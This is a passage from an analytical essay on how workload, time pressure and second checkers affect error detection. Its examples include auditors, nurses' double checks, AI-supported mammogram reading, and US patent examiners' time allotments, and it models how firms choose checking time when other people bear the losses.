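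Firms can relieve the peak by doing more of the work before the year ends. In the Korean data, auditors already worked about two thirds of their hours by then. Peak audits suffered less when more of the work was done early, but firms did no more early work on them than on other audits. Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger (2024) used confidential data in *The Economics of Audit Production* and also found that audits were more effective when teams did more of the work before the final phase. Differences between clients could explain part of this, since a company with orderly records is easier to audit early.

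### Workload per partner, per office and per employee

Other studies compare busy auditors with less busy ones. Chang, Luo and Zhou (2017), in *Audit deficiency and auditor workload*, studied the smaller US firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years. Firms with more listed clients per partner or per professional employee were more likely to have a deficient audit, to have missed a breach of accounting rules, and to have a deficiency that led to a significant adjustment or restatement. The number of clients is a crude measure of workload because it counts small and large companies equally and leaves out the firm's other work.

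Westfall, Harris and Williams (2018), in *Workload Leverage and the Effect on Audit Quality*, compared individual offices instead, using 2,979 yearly observations from 2005 to 2014. They divided the total assets of an office's larger December clients by its number of employees. The results differed by type of firm:

- At offices outside the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the odds of a restatement rose by 2.5% for each standard deviation of workload. At the smallest firms, they rose by 4%.
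- At Big Four offices, restatements by these larger clients showed no significant link with workload. Restatements by smaller clients, which have later deadlines, did increase.

Westfall and colleagues suggest that the Big Four can move staff between offices more easily, and that these firms put their largest clients first and leave the smaller ones to tired auditors.

The effects are tiny. On average, about 7% of an office's clients restated their accounts, and a 2.5% increase in the odds would raise that to 7.2%, or about one extra restatement for every 600 clients. The workload measure appears to be a logarithm. If so, one standard deviation across all the offices is roughly a fifteenfold difference in assets per employee, which probably reflects the kind of client more than how hard the auditors are working. A bank can have enormous assets without needing proportionately more audit work.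 A measure this rough could hide a larger effect of workload.

*Does Audit Partner Workload Compression Affect Audit Quality?* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) measures the workloads of individual partners in China, which is possible because auditors there must sign their reports. Busier partners were less likely to qualify their opinions or add a warning, and their clients were more likely to report small profits. These partners may have found fewer problems, or demanded more evidence before raising one. Regulators did not sanction them more often, and Chen and colleagues conclude that heavy workloads do mild harm but do not necessarily lead to fraud or other disasters.

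Comparisons like these can understate or overstate the harm from overwork. Heo and colleagues cite an argument by Goodwin and Wu (2016) that partners take on as many clients as they can handle. A very able partner would then have more clients and still do good work, just as the fastest factory inspectors can be the most accurate, which would hide the harm. But a badly run firm might both overload its staff and do poor audits for other reasons, which would make the harm look greater than it is.

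### When deadlines and year-ends move

Changes that auditors didn't choose give better evidence. In the 2000s, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shortened the deadline for larger listed companies to file their accounts. Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that earnings quality fell only where the auditor actually had fewer days to finish, and fell more at the smaller affected companies. *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* found that new misstatements became more likely just after the change.

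Even here, other things changed along with the time for checking. The companies' own accountants also had less time, so the draft accounts may have contained more errors before the audit. *Unexpected Consequences* reports that new rules also added to the work in the same period. It found that the strain spread to smaller companies whose deadlines had not moved but whose auditors had many clients affected by the rules.

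*Distracted Auditors*, by Hadjigavriel, Hansen and Vazquez, studies auditors who had a client sued over something unrelated to accounting. During these lawsuits, the auditors' other clients in distant cities had more restatements than those in the auditor's own city. The lawsuit probably didn't make the other clients' bookkeeping worse, so this is fairly good evidence that auditors miss more when something else takes up their attention.

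The main contrary evidence comes from companies that changed their year-end. *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality* (Pacheco Paredes and Wheatley, 2019) found that companies that moved to a less busy period paid lower audit fees and their auditors put in less effort, but audit quality did not change. This looks like a pure saving for the client, who pays for the audit while investors bear the cost of missed errors.

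Following the same companies removes many of the differences between clients that complicate the other studies. But the result doesn't show that the busy season is harmless. If auditors were less tired but also did less work, the two effects could have cancelled out. A modest effect would also be very hard to detect. A simple comparison would need about 5,000 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing misstatement rates of 10.1% and 11.8%.

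### Fewer deficiencies in 2025

The PCAOB's latest inspections suggest that audits have improved quickly. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
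| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB chooses most of these audits because they look risky, so the rates don't describe audits in general. It inspected 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025, which is too few to say much about the differences between those firms. However, the fall across all four, from 20% to 8%, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Deloitte and EY partly credit technology. Deloitte describes its approach as led by people and powered by AI, and EY points to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. AI tools may well have helped, but their effect can't be separated from that of better training or staffing in the inspection results. A tool that gathers and files evidence could also reduce deficiencies without helping auditors notice more misstatements.

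CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the PCAOB may also have become more lenient after the SEC replaced most of its board and cut its budget and staff. The earlier trend would have led to a Big Four rate of 14 to 17% in 2025 instead of 8%. The post describes this as speculation, since the inspection process is confidential. Leniency also wouldn't explain the improvement in 2024, which the PCAOB reported before most of those changes.

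Staffing may also affect audit quality. In interviews that began in 2023, people at all six firms told PCAOB researchers that a staff shortage had contributed to deficiencies or worried them, according to CFO Brew's *Is the accounting shortage behind the drop in audit quality?*. Firms had fewer deficiencies when more interviewees had started their careers there, but six firms are too few to show that experience was the reason.

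Better data on hours would help test these explanations. The PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (November 2024) set out rules that would have required firms to report the average weekly hours of their partners and managers, including figures for individual audits. The rules needed the SEC's approval, but the PCAOB withdrew them in February 2025 (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules*, 2025).

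## Two checkers in place of one slower checker

An employer who wants fewer errors to escape can give each checker more time or pay a second person to check the same work. If both options double the hours, they cost about the same. The usual argument for a second person is that if each checker misses 5% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 5% of 5%, or 1 error in 400.

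The figure of 1 in 400 sometimes has another meaning. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, lists a 1998 study in which an independent check caught 95% of dispensing errors and cut the error rate from 5% to 0.25%, or 1 in 400. In that study, the 5% is the staff's error rate before the check, and only one person checked.

The multiplication shows that two checks are better than one, but not that two people are better than one person given twice as much time.

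### One slow check or two fast ones

Under the exponential search model, a checker who searches for t seconds has a probability of exp(−t/τ) of not coming upon a given error. If two checkers each search for t seconds, the probability that neither comes upon it is exp(−t/τ) × exp(−t/τ), or exp(−2t/τ), the same as for one checker who searches for 2t seconds. Adding a second checker is therefore better than doubling the first checker's time only if the second can recognise errors that the first can't.

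Suppose each checker has a detection ceiling, c, of 75%. If their blind spots are independent, the two of them could recognise 94% of errors between them. The table compares one slow checker with two fast ones who each get half the time:

| Search time of each fast checker | One slow checker | Two fast checkers, same blind spots | Two fast checkers, independent blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of τ | 30% | 30% | 30% |
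| τ | 65% | 65% | 72% |
| Three times τ | 75% | 75% | 92% |

Let u be the chance of coming upon an error in t seconds, and let s be the share of errors that only the second checker can recognise. If the two are equally skilled, only the first can recognise another share s. The pair finds 2su of these one-sided errors. The slow checker can recognise only half of them and finds s(2u − u²) in 2t seconds. Both arrangements do equally well on the errors that both people recognise, so the whole gain from the second person is the difference, su².

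If the checkers' blind spots are independent, s is c(1 − c), or about 19% in this example. But u² is very small when both checkers are rushed, so two hurried people are hardly better than one unhurried person, even if the two know very different things.

Fixed handling time favours the single checker, because a second person has to pick up and turn every item again. On the curve for the steel bars, two inspectors who each spend two minutes on a bar would find 60% of the defects between them, while one inspector who spends four minutes would find 84%. Systematic searchers can also duplicate each other's work. If two people start at the same corner of a plate and run out of time halfway, both have searched the same half. Starting from opposite ends would fix this without adding time.

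A second checker also changes the number of false alarms. The checker in the first section's example finds 80% of defective items and rejects 2% of good ones. If two such checkers are independent and either can reject an item, they find 96% of the defective items and reject 4% of the good ones. If both have to agree, they reject almost no good items but find only 64% of the defective ones.

### Misses that happen again

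Whether another look helps depends on why the first one failed. *Errors in visual search* describes experiments that separated misses due to chance from misses that recur. People searched for a T among Ls, and each display appeared twice, mixed in with hundreds of others. A person who misses 20% of targets each time should miss 4% of targets on both showings if the misses are purely chance, and the same 20% on both if they depend entirely on the display.

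Results between these extremes indicate a mixture. Let P₁ and P₂ be the miss rates on the first and second showings, and P₁₂ the share of targets missed both times. The share that the person will always miss is then

(P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂).

Suppose someone misses 20% of targets on each look and 10% on both looks. The formula implies that they will always miss 8.6% of the targets and have a 12.5% chance of missing any other target on each look. A second look lowers their misses from 20% to 10%, but a third would lower them only to 8.75%.

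In the search model, the share of targets always missed corresponds to 1 − c, and the chance of missing any other target to exp(−t/τ). Two passes at the same speed can therefore give rough estimates of the ceiling, c, and the mean search time, τ. The estimates are rough because a chance miss may also come from a lapse of attention or a wrong key press.

Misses recurred mainly when the letters were faint, so the researchers tried to guide people's attention. A dot that jumped around the display didn't help, and neither did a square that moved over it in a spiral. Drawing a box around every letter reduced the recurring misses but slowed people down. The boxes probably drew attention to faint letters that people would otherwise have overlooked.

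These experiments gave the same person a second look, whereas *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) studied checks by two different people. In the first experiment, 60 people searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in one in ten images. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Neither inspector saw the other's results. The computers were not really connected, and Cymek combined the pairs' results afterwards.

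People working alone found 40% of the targets. In pairs, the first inspector found 50%, the second found 46%, and the two together found 71%. If the partners' misses were independent, the pairs would have found 73%, so their misses overlapped only slightly more than independence predicts. Cymek instead compares the pairs with people working alone and concludes that the pairs did slightly better than independence predicts. They did better in that comparison because the people in pairs also found more targets individually, a difference that could be due to chance.

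The experiment had no group that worked alone with twice the time. The pairs spent a combined 15.3 seconds per image, compared with 8.0 for people working alone. The search model predicts that people working alone would have found 64% of the targets in double the time, if they could have recognised every target. Most of the pairs' advantage may therefore have come from the extra searching rather than from the second person.

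Misses overlapped more in Panko's groups of spreadsheet checkers, perhaps because some of those errors take knowledge to recognise.

### Nurses who check each other's work

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. In an *independent* double check, each nurse checks the drug, dose and other details separately. In a *primed* check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by holding up a syringe and asking whether it contains five milligrams.

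Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. According to the consultancy Human Reliability (2024), the nurses complied with the double-checking policy more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of administrations had a truly independent check. Where double-checking was mandatory, it had no significant association with fewer errors. This doesn't prove that the checks were useless, because nurses skipped so few required checks that there were few unchecked doses for comparison. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, which Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) converts to 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

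Lean Blog also points out that the second nurse is usually on the same ward and shift, with the same workload, looking at the same vial. Whatever misled the first nurse may also mislead the second.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that got past a double check. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but missed it. In the other 15, the check apparently didn't cover that step. More time might help nurses check a step they would otherwise omit, but it would help less with a step that both nurses had looked at and accepted.

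Other hospital evidence is mixed. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If the two groups of medicines were otherwise alike, the second nurse caught about 29% of the errors that the first let through. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and found only three of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks.

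A randomised simulation published in 2026 gives clearer evidence because the researchers planted the errors and made sure that the double checks were independent. In two-hour sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines under both procedures, finding 66% of the errors with a single check and 78% with a double check. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, double checks would have found about 89%, so adding a second nurse produced roughly half of the expected improvement.

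Only experienced nurses benefited, and their detection rate rose from 63% with a single check to 83% with a double check. For nurses with less than five years' experience, the rates were 73% and 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. The double check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. As in Cymek's experiment, nobody tested what one nurse would have found with the extra time.

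In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 participants look for misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together, which can help an employer decide how two checkers should work. The published summary includes no comparison with a single checker, so the result doesn't show whether a second checker is worth paying for.

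### Relaxing because someone else is checking

Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. Checkers working in pairs have an obvious temptation to do this, because one may catch an error that the other misses, and it may be hard to tell afterwards who was careless.

In the randomised simulation, early-career nurses found 26% more errors when they were the only checker than when they were the first of two. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports a similar effect among people monitoring an automated process while doing other tasks. When people worked with a partner and expected to be evaluated only as a team, they checked the process less often and found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone. The partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

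Reduced effort alone doesn't easily explain a loss that large. If someone working alone finds 60% of failures, two people who each find 25% fewer would find 45% each. Together they would find about 70% if their misses were independent. A 25% drop cancels the benefit of a second person only when one person working alone finds about 89%. So either people working alone were very good at this task, or partners tended to miss the same failures. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they worked as hard as those who were alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

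Seeing the first checker's results seems to affect search time more than knowing that a second check will happen. In Cymek's first experiment, inspectors saw nothing of each other's work and searched as long as people working alone. In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct and complete for the first three quarters of the images. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, but only the difference from first inspectors was statistically significant.

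In the last quarter, the marks stopped without warning. The second inspectors found 34% of the nine targets there, compared with 36% for people working alone. This suggests little or no harm, but the evidence is weak, with only nine targets and 19 people in each group.

The first checker's reputation may also affect the second checker's work. Cymek describes an experiment in which people checked a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable.

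People can also become less attentive without working any faster. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students inspect images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had marked 91 of the 96 defects. Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it missed, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and took their time, so a supervisor who recorded only time and coverage would not have noticed the difference.

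The robot was still a great help, and a first checker this good makes some loafing tolerable. It missed five of the 96 defects, and the students who followed it missed fewer than two of those five. Students working alone would have missed about 15 if they had found the same 84% of all 96.

### The second inspector's harder job

When the first inspector removes the errors they find, the second faces a much lower prevalence of errors. Suppose 10,000 items include 1,000 errors, and the first inspector misses 19% of them. The second then receives about 9,190 items with 190 errors, a prevalence of 2%.

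Because of the low-prevalence effect, the second inspector will probably miss a larger share of the errors than the first. If the miss rate rose to 31%, as it did at this prevalence in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the second inspector would miss 59 errors, compared with 36 if prevalence made no difference. The first inspector checks about 12 items for each error found, and the second about 70.

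The remaining errors are also harder than average. In the example with a 75% ceiling and a search time of τ, each checker finds 47% of the errors in fresh work. But the first checker leaves behind every error they can't recognise, so a second checker with the same blind spots would find only 33% of what remains. A manager comparing the two rates might conclude that the second checker was careless, though both were equally good.

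Both problems disappear if the second person checks the work before anyone removes the errors and without knowing what the first person found. The second person will then find many of the same errors as the first, and these duplicates make it possible to measure how much their misses overlap.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. This improves detection but doubles the workload, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. Even so, the German programme found only about 70 to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The rest were mostly interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due.

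More careful reading could not have caught most of these cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had an interval cancer. They saw signs of cancer in only 31%. If that share also holds in Germany, about 20% of all cancers there were invisible to radiologists at screening, and radiologists missed only about 9% that were visible. A third radiologist or more time would then raise detection from 70% to at most about 79%.

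An AI system may have different blind spots from human readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, an AI system gave its highest score of ten to about 45% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer. Some of these scores may reflect a woman's general risk rather than a visible tumour. Still, this kind of difference between checkers is an advantage under the formula su².

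The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest, about 90%, to one. It also marked suspicious areas for them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the number of cancers found and a 44% reduction in reading work. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the follow-up:

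| | Two radiologists | AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Detection rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed that interval cancers were not meaningfully more common with AI support, but the small fall in their rate could be due to chance. If all the additional cancers found with AI support would otherwise have surfaced as interval cancers, the interval rate would have fallen by 1.4 per 1,000 instead of 0.2. So most of them must have been cancers that a later screening would have found or that might never have caused symptoms. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the organisation's expert panel considers a sign of real benefit.

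Large programmes outside MASAI had similar results, though they did not assign women at random. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI support, while the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women for further tests.

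These programmes mostly used AI to sort mammograms or assist radiologists. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested AI as a direct replacement for the second radiologist, using past mammograms from 50,000 women in the UK. When the AI and the first radiologist disagreed, other radiologists arbitrated, as they normally do. One radiologist and AI were about as accurate as two radiologists. The arbitrators rightly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer, so part of the AI's benefit was lost.

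A much larger UK trial, called EDITH, has just begun. It will test whether software can replace the second mammogram reader, and will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*Real potential but not a quick fix*).

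### When to pay for a second checker

An employer can find out which option is better by extending the repeated-search experiment to two people. One checker examines a batch with seeded errors twice, some weeks apart, and a second checker examines it once. Suppose the first checker misses 40% of the errors on each pass and 25% on both, while 15% are missed after one pass by each checker. The first checker's second pass represents doubling the time, so using a different person instead would catch another 10% of the errors. If both methods missed the same share, the employer should give one checker more time, which avoids the extra handling and any temptation to loaf.

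More time is usually the better purchase when checkers are hurried, when each item takes long to handle, or when the errors are obvious to anyone who looks at them. A second checker is worth more when the first already has enough time and still misses errors that someone with other training would recognise. A software company might get more from adding a security specialist than from adding another programmer like the first. (In the Lucent experiment, four reviewers drawn from the same pool found no more defects than two.)

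The second checker should work without seeing the first one's results and should expect feedback on their own performance. Someone must also have the time and knowledge to settle disagreements, or the second opinion will often be wasted.

Not every item needs the second check. Suppose 10,000 items contain 300 errors that the first checker missed, and a risk score places half of those errors in the riskiest tenth of the items. A second checker who finds 60% of the remaining errors would catch 90 in those 1,000 items and another 90 in the other 9,000. The MASAI trial used the second radiologist in much the same way, and the hours saved could go toward reading the rest more slowly.

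## Who sets the speed and who pays for the errors missed

An employer will pay for more checking time only if the errors caught would have cost the employer more than the extra time. Often the errors harm somebody else. A pharmacy chain can set the number of prescriptions per hour while patients take the wrong medicine, and a company pays for its own audit while investors rely on the result. The search model can be used to calculate how much the detection rate falls when missed errors mostly harm people other than the employer.

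### The cheapest checking time

Suppose a firm pays a checker w per second, a share p of items contain an error, and each escaped error causes a loss of L. The firm bears a share s of that loss. If the checker can recognise every error and spends no time on handling, the average cost to the firm of an item checked for t seconds is

C(t) = wt + spL exp(−t/τ).

The first term is wages and the second is the firm's share of the losses from missed errors. One more second costs w and saves (spL/τ) exp(−t/τ). The firm's cost is lowest when these are equal, which happens when

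exp(−t/τ) = wτ/(spL), or t = τ ln(spL/(wτ)).

The left side of the first equation is the miss rate, which is therefore proportional to 1/s. A firm that bears half as much of the loss will let through twice as many errors. If spL is no more than wτ, even the first second of checking costs more than it saves, so the firm won't check at all.

The table assumes a mean search time of 10 seconds, a wage of one cent per second ($36 an hour), errors in 1% of items, and a loss of $500 per escaped error:

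| Share of loss the firm bears | Seconds per item | Errors missed | Cost per item to the firm | Cost per item to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39 | 2% | $0.49 | $0.49 |
| 10% | 16 | 20% | $0.26 | $1.16 |
| 4% | 7 | 50% | $0.17 | $2.57 |
| 2% or less | 0 | 100% | $0.10 or less | $5.00 |

A firm that bears a tenth of the loss from missed errors saves 14 cents per item by checking for 16 seconds instead of 39, while other people lose 81 cents. Customers would pay the firm 14 cents per item to slow down if they knew this, but they rarely know how many errors it misses.

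The problem won't show up in the firm's accounts either. In the first three rows, missed errors cost the firm the same 10 cents per item, because the number of misses rises as fast as the firm's share of each loss falls.

A firm will pay for less checking when errors are rare, just as X-ray screeners quit sooner when targets are rare. If errors fall from 1% of items to 0.1%, a firm that bears the full loss will cut its checking time to 16 seconds per item and miss 20% of the errors, so two errors per 10,000 items will still get through. Better work before the check therefore saves the firm checking time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach customers. The same algebra applies to AI drafts as they improve.

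Fixed handling time can make a firm suddenly stop checking. If each item also takes five seconds to handle, checking stops being worthwhile once the firm's share of the loss drops below about 4.7%. At that point, the firm would go from catching 58% of errors to catching none.

### Do people stop at the right time?

Drury's *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* used the economically best speed to decide how many inspectors a factory needs. With the figures above, checking 10,000 items a day takes about 14 people working eight-hour shifts if the firm bears the full loss, and about six if it bears a tenth. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) extended the calculation to products with several types of fault, for both self-paced and externally paced work. Each type of fault can have its own search time, so the paper finds the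 best speed numerically instead of from one simple formula.

A systematic searcher should stop at different points from a random one. During the first pass over an item, every second examines the same amount of new material, so if the pass is worth starting, the checker should finish it. Suppose a pass takes ten seconds and finds half of the remaining errors. With the same costs as before, a checker should make five passes if the firm bears the full loss, which leaves 3% of errors missed. If the firm bears a tenth of the loss, the checker should make only two passes, which leaves 25% missed.

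*Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001) tested ten people on a task that combined searching and deciding. They stopped after complete passes, as they should have, and adjusted their criterion to the costs and the chance of a defect. But they often used simpler rules, such as always stopping after one pass. In the example, an inspector who follows that rule misses half of the errors, however much each one costs. A firm that bears the full loss therefore can't assume that inspectors who set their own pace will choose the best pace.

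### Patent examiners

Patent examination is a good test of these ideas because the employer sets the hours and outsiders bear most of the cost of mistakes. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) searches earlier patents and publications, known as *prior art*, to check whether an invention is new and not obvious. An escaped error is a patent the office should have refused, which can keep prices high for years or force competitors to fight it in court.

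The law presumes that an applicant deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding grounds for refusal is supposed to grant it. Rushed examiners should therefore grant more patents.

Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including the search and all correspondence. The patent office allots time by technology and pay grade, and has changed the allotments little since 1976. It cuts an examiner's allotment by 10 to 15% with each promotion because it assumes that senior examiners work faster. For an application about artificial intelligence, the allotment falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, it falls from 19.7 to 10.2. Examiners can move time between applications but are under pressure to meet a quota every two weeks.

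Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that more experienced examiners cited less prior art and granted more patents, but couldn't tell whether the cause was experience or the shorter time allotted per application. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, separated the two by comparing each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, using data on about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so newly promoted examiners shouldn't receive better ones.

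The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, as an examiner rises from GS-7 to GS-14 and loses about half of the allotted time:

| | Overall average | Change | Change after adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 | +10.3 |
| Share of rejections that were for obviousness | 45% | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | 55% | −5.1 | −2.0 |
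| US patents also granted in Europe and Japan | 44% | – | −7.0 |

Obviousness takes the longest to show, because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents. The last row covers inventions whose owners sought patents in the US, Europe and Japan. The European and Japanese offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application, so their refusals suggest that the additional US patents were weaker than average, though they don't prove that any particular patent was invalid.

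These figures imply a rough miss rate. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would grant about 54% of applications if every examiner had GS-7 hours. If those decisions were all correct, 46% of applications would deserve refusal, and GS-14 examiners would wrongly grant about 40% of those. The smaller estimate, which adjusts for experience, implies that they would wrongly grant roughly a quarter. Under either estimate, examiners given half the time would still catch most of the bad applications, but nobody has shown that GS-7 hours are enough for correct decisions.

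The timing of the changes supports the explanation based on hours. An examiner's grant rate jumped at promotion and then gradually fell. By the ninth year at GS-14, it was more than five points lower than on arrival at that grade. The rate should have kept rising if senior examiners had simply grown lazier. Pay rises within a grade, which didn't reduce the hours, produced no such jump.

Lighter supervision is a more serious rival explanation. Before the last two promotions, examiners can go through a trial period in which reviewers look at more of their work. According to the advocacy site Patent Progress, examiners allowed applications in about 32.5% of decisions before the trial and 27.5% during it, and the rate rebounded afterwards. Some of the jump at those two promotions may therefore reflect the end of the trial. But 14.8 of the 18.6 points come from earlier promotions, which bring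 no formal change in supervision. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may still have informally checked less.

Their later study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), adds evidence from drug patents. After an examiner was promoted, the share of their "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or the way patients take it, that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. Promotion had no such effect on patents for active ingredients, which are easier to search because a chemical structure defines the invention. In 2010, the U.S. office gave all examiners two more hours per application, and the signs of validity improved. The extra time was not tied to promotion, but the office also changed examiners' work credits and appraisals that year.

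Wilson-deGrazia (2019) objects in *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* that senior examiners have learned to work more efficiently. In one chapter, Wilson-deGrazia and two colleagues report that senior examiners more often negotiate changes with an applicant before issuing a first decision. These negotiations explain most of the rise in immediate grants, and the resulting patents were narrowed about as much as those granted after one formal rejection. Negotiation also cut the remaining waiting time by more than half, and the three researchers warn that longer time allotments might discourage it.

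This is a good reason not to treat a quick grant as careless, but it only partly answers Frakes and Wasserman. They studied final outcomes as well as effort, and earlier negotiation doesn't readily explain why foreign offices refused more of the same inventions. A narrower patent can still be invalid. Even after accounting for negotiation, Wilson-deGrazia and colleagues found more immediate grants and a difference in quality at GS-14, the grade with the fewest hours.

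IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) attacked the premise that the patent office issues many bad patents but raised little objection to longer examination.

### Why the patent office might choose short hours

The US patent office loses little money when it grants a bad patent, and may even gain some. Wasserman told the US Senate that the office collects issuance and renewal fees on the patents it grants, and that it grants more when its budget is short. Wasserman proposed charging applicants the full cost of examination and abolishing the issuance fee.

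If money were the only motive, the patent office would hardly examine anything. In *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, Matcham concludes from a model that screening works relatively well, largely because examiners are well motivated. A conscientious checker behaves as if s were higher than the employer's finances imply, as far as the allotted hours permit.

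Giving examiners more time per application would also make inventors wait longer. According to the USPTO, the number of unexamined applications rose from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, and the wait for a first decision rose from 14.8 to 20.5 months. Managers may put too much weight on speed because a backlog is easy to see and bad patents are hard to count. In focus groups for *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, nearly 50 examiners said they put output before quality. GAO had found the same emphasis in 2016.

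Applicants also affect the pace, because they decide how many applications to file. Naito (2026) reports in *Flow-by-Flow* that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the workload grew by 30% a year, doubling the number of examiners would offset only 2.6 years of growth.

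Lemley argued in 2001 that short examinations could be efficient if courts later corrected the mistakes that mattered. Few patents ever reach court, so examining all of them carefully could waste money. Frakes and Wasserman, however, calculate that longer examinations would save more on lawsuits than they cost. For secondary drug patents, they estimate that spending 50% more time on one year's applications would bring forward competition from cheaper generic drugs by a total of 16.9 years across all approved drugs. Patients would gain far more than the examiners' time would cost, but lower profits might discourage companies from developing new drugs, so the overall benefit remains uncertain.

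### Making the firm pay

The most direct remedy is to make a firm compensate people for the errors it misses. If every victim recovered the full loss, s would be 1, and the cheapest checking time for the firm would also be the cheapest for everyone. (It would still let a few errors through, because catching them would cost more than they do.)

Hospitals bear only a small part of the cost of injuries caused by medical care. In *Who Pays for Medical Errors?*, Mello, Studdert and colleagues (2007) estimated these costs at 24 hospitals in Utah and Colorado, using 1992 records. The injuries cost an average of $2,013 per admission, including patients' lost income and, where there was negligence, their suffering. Hospitals bore $238 of this, in insurance premiums and care they couldn't bill for. The paper gives the hospitals' share as 22%, an average that counts each hospital equally. Dividing the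 average dollar amounts gives 12%.

Even 12% may overstate the hospital's incentive to prevent an injury. The time it spends on checking depends on how much it saves by catching one more error. Insurance premiums made up $123 of the $238, and a hospital saves little on premiums if they depend little on its own record. Without premiums, its share is about 6%. In the example, a firm with that share would miss a third of errors. The Cato Institute's *Reforming medical malpractice insurance* likewise criticizes doctors' insurance for spreading the cost of one doctor's negligence over everyone who pays premiums.

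Only 2.5% of the patients injured by negligence in the Utah and Colorado data filed a claim, and only about half of claimants receive any money, according to Mello and colleagues. If one victim in 80 is paid, courts would have to award 80 times the harm to make the firm bear the full expected loss. Hospitals also have less incentive to be careful when they pay unjustified claims. *From Medical Malpractice to Quality Assurance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes research in which invalid claims outnumbered valid ones by three to one.

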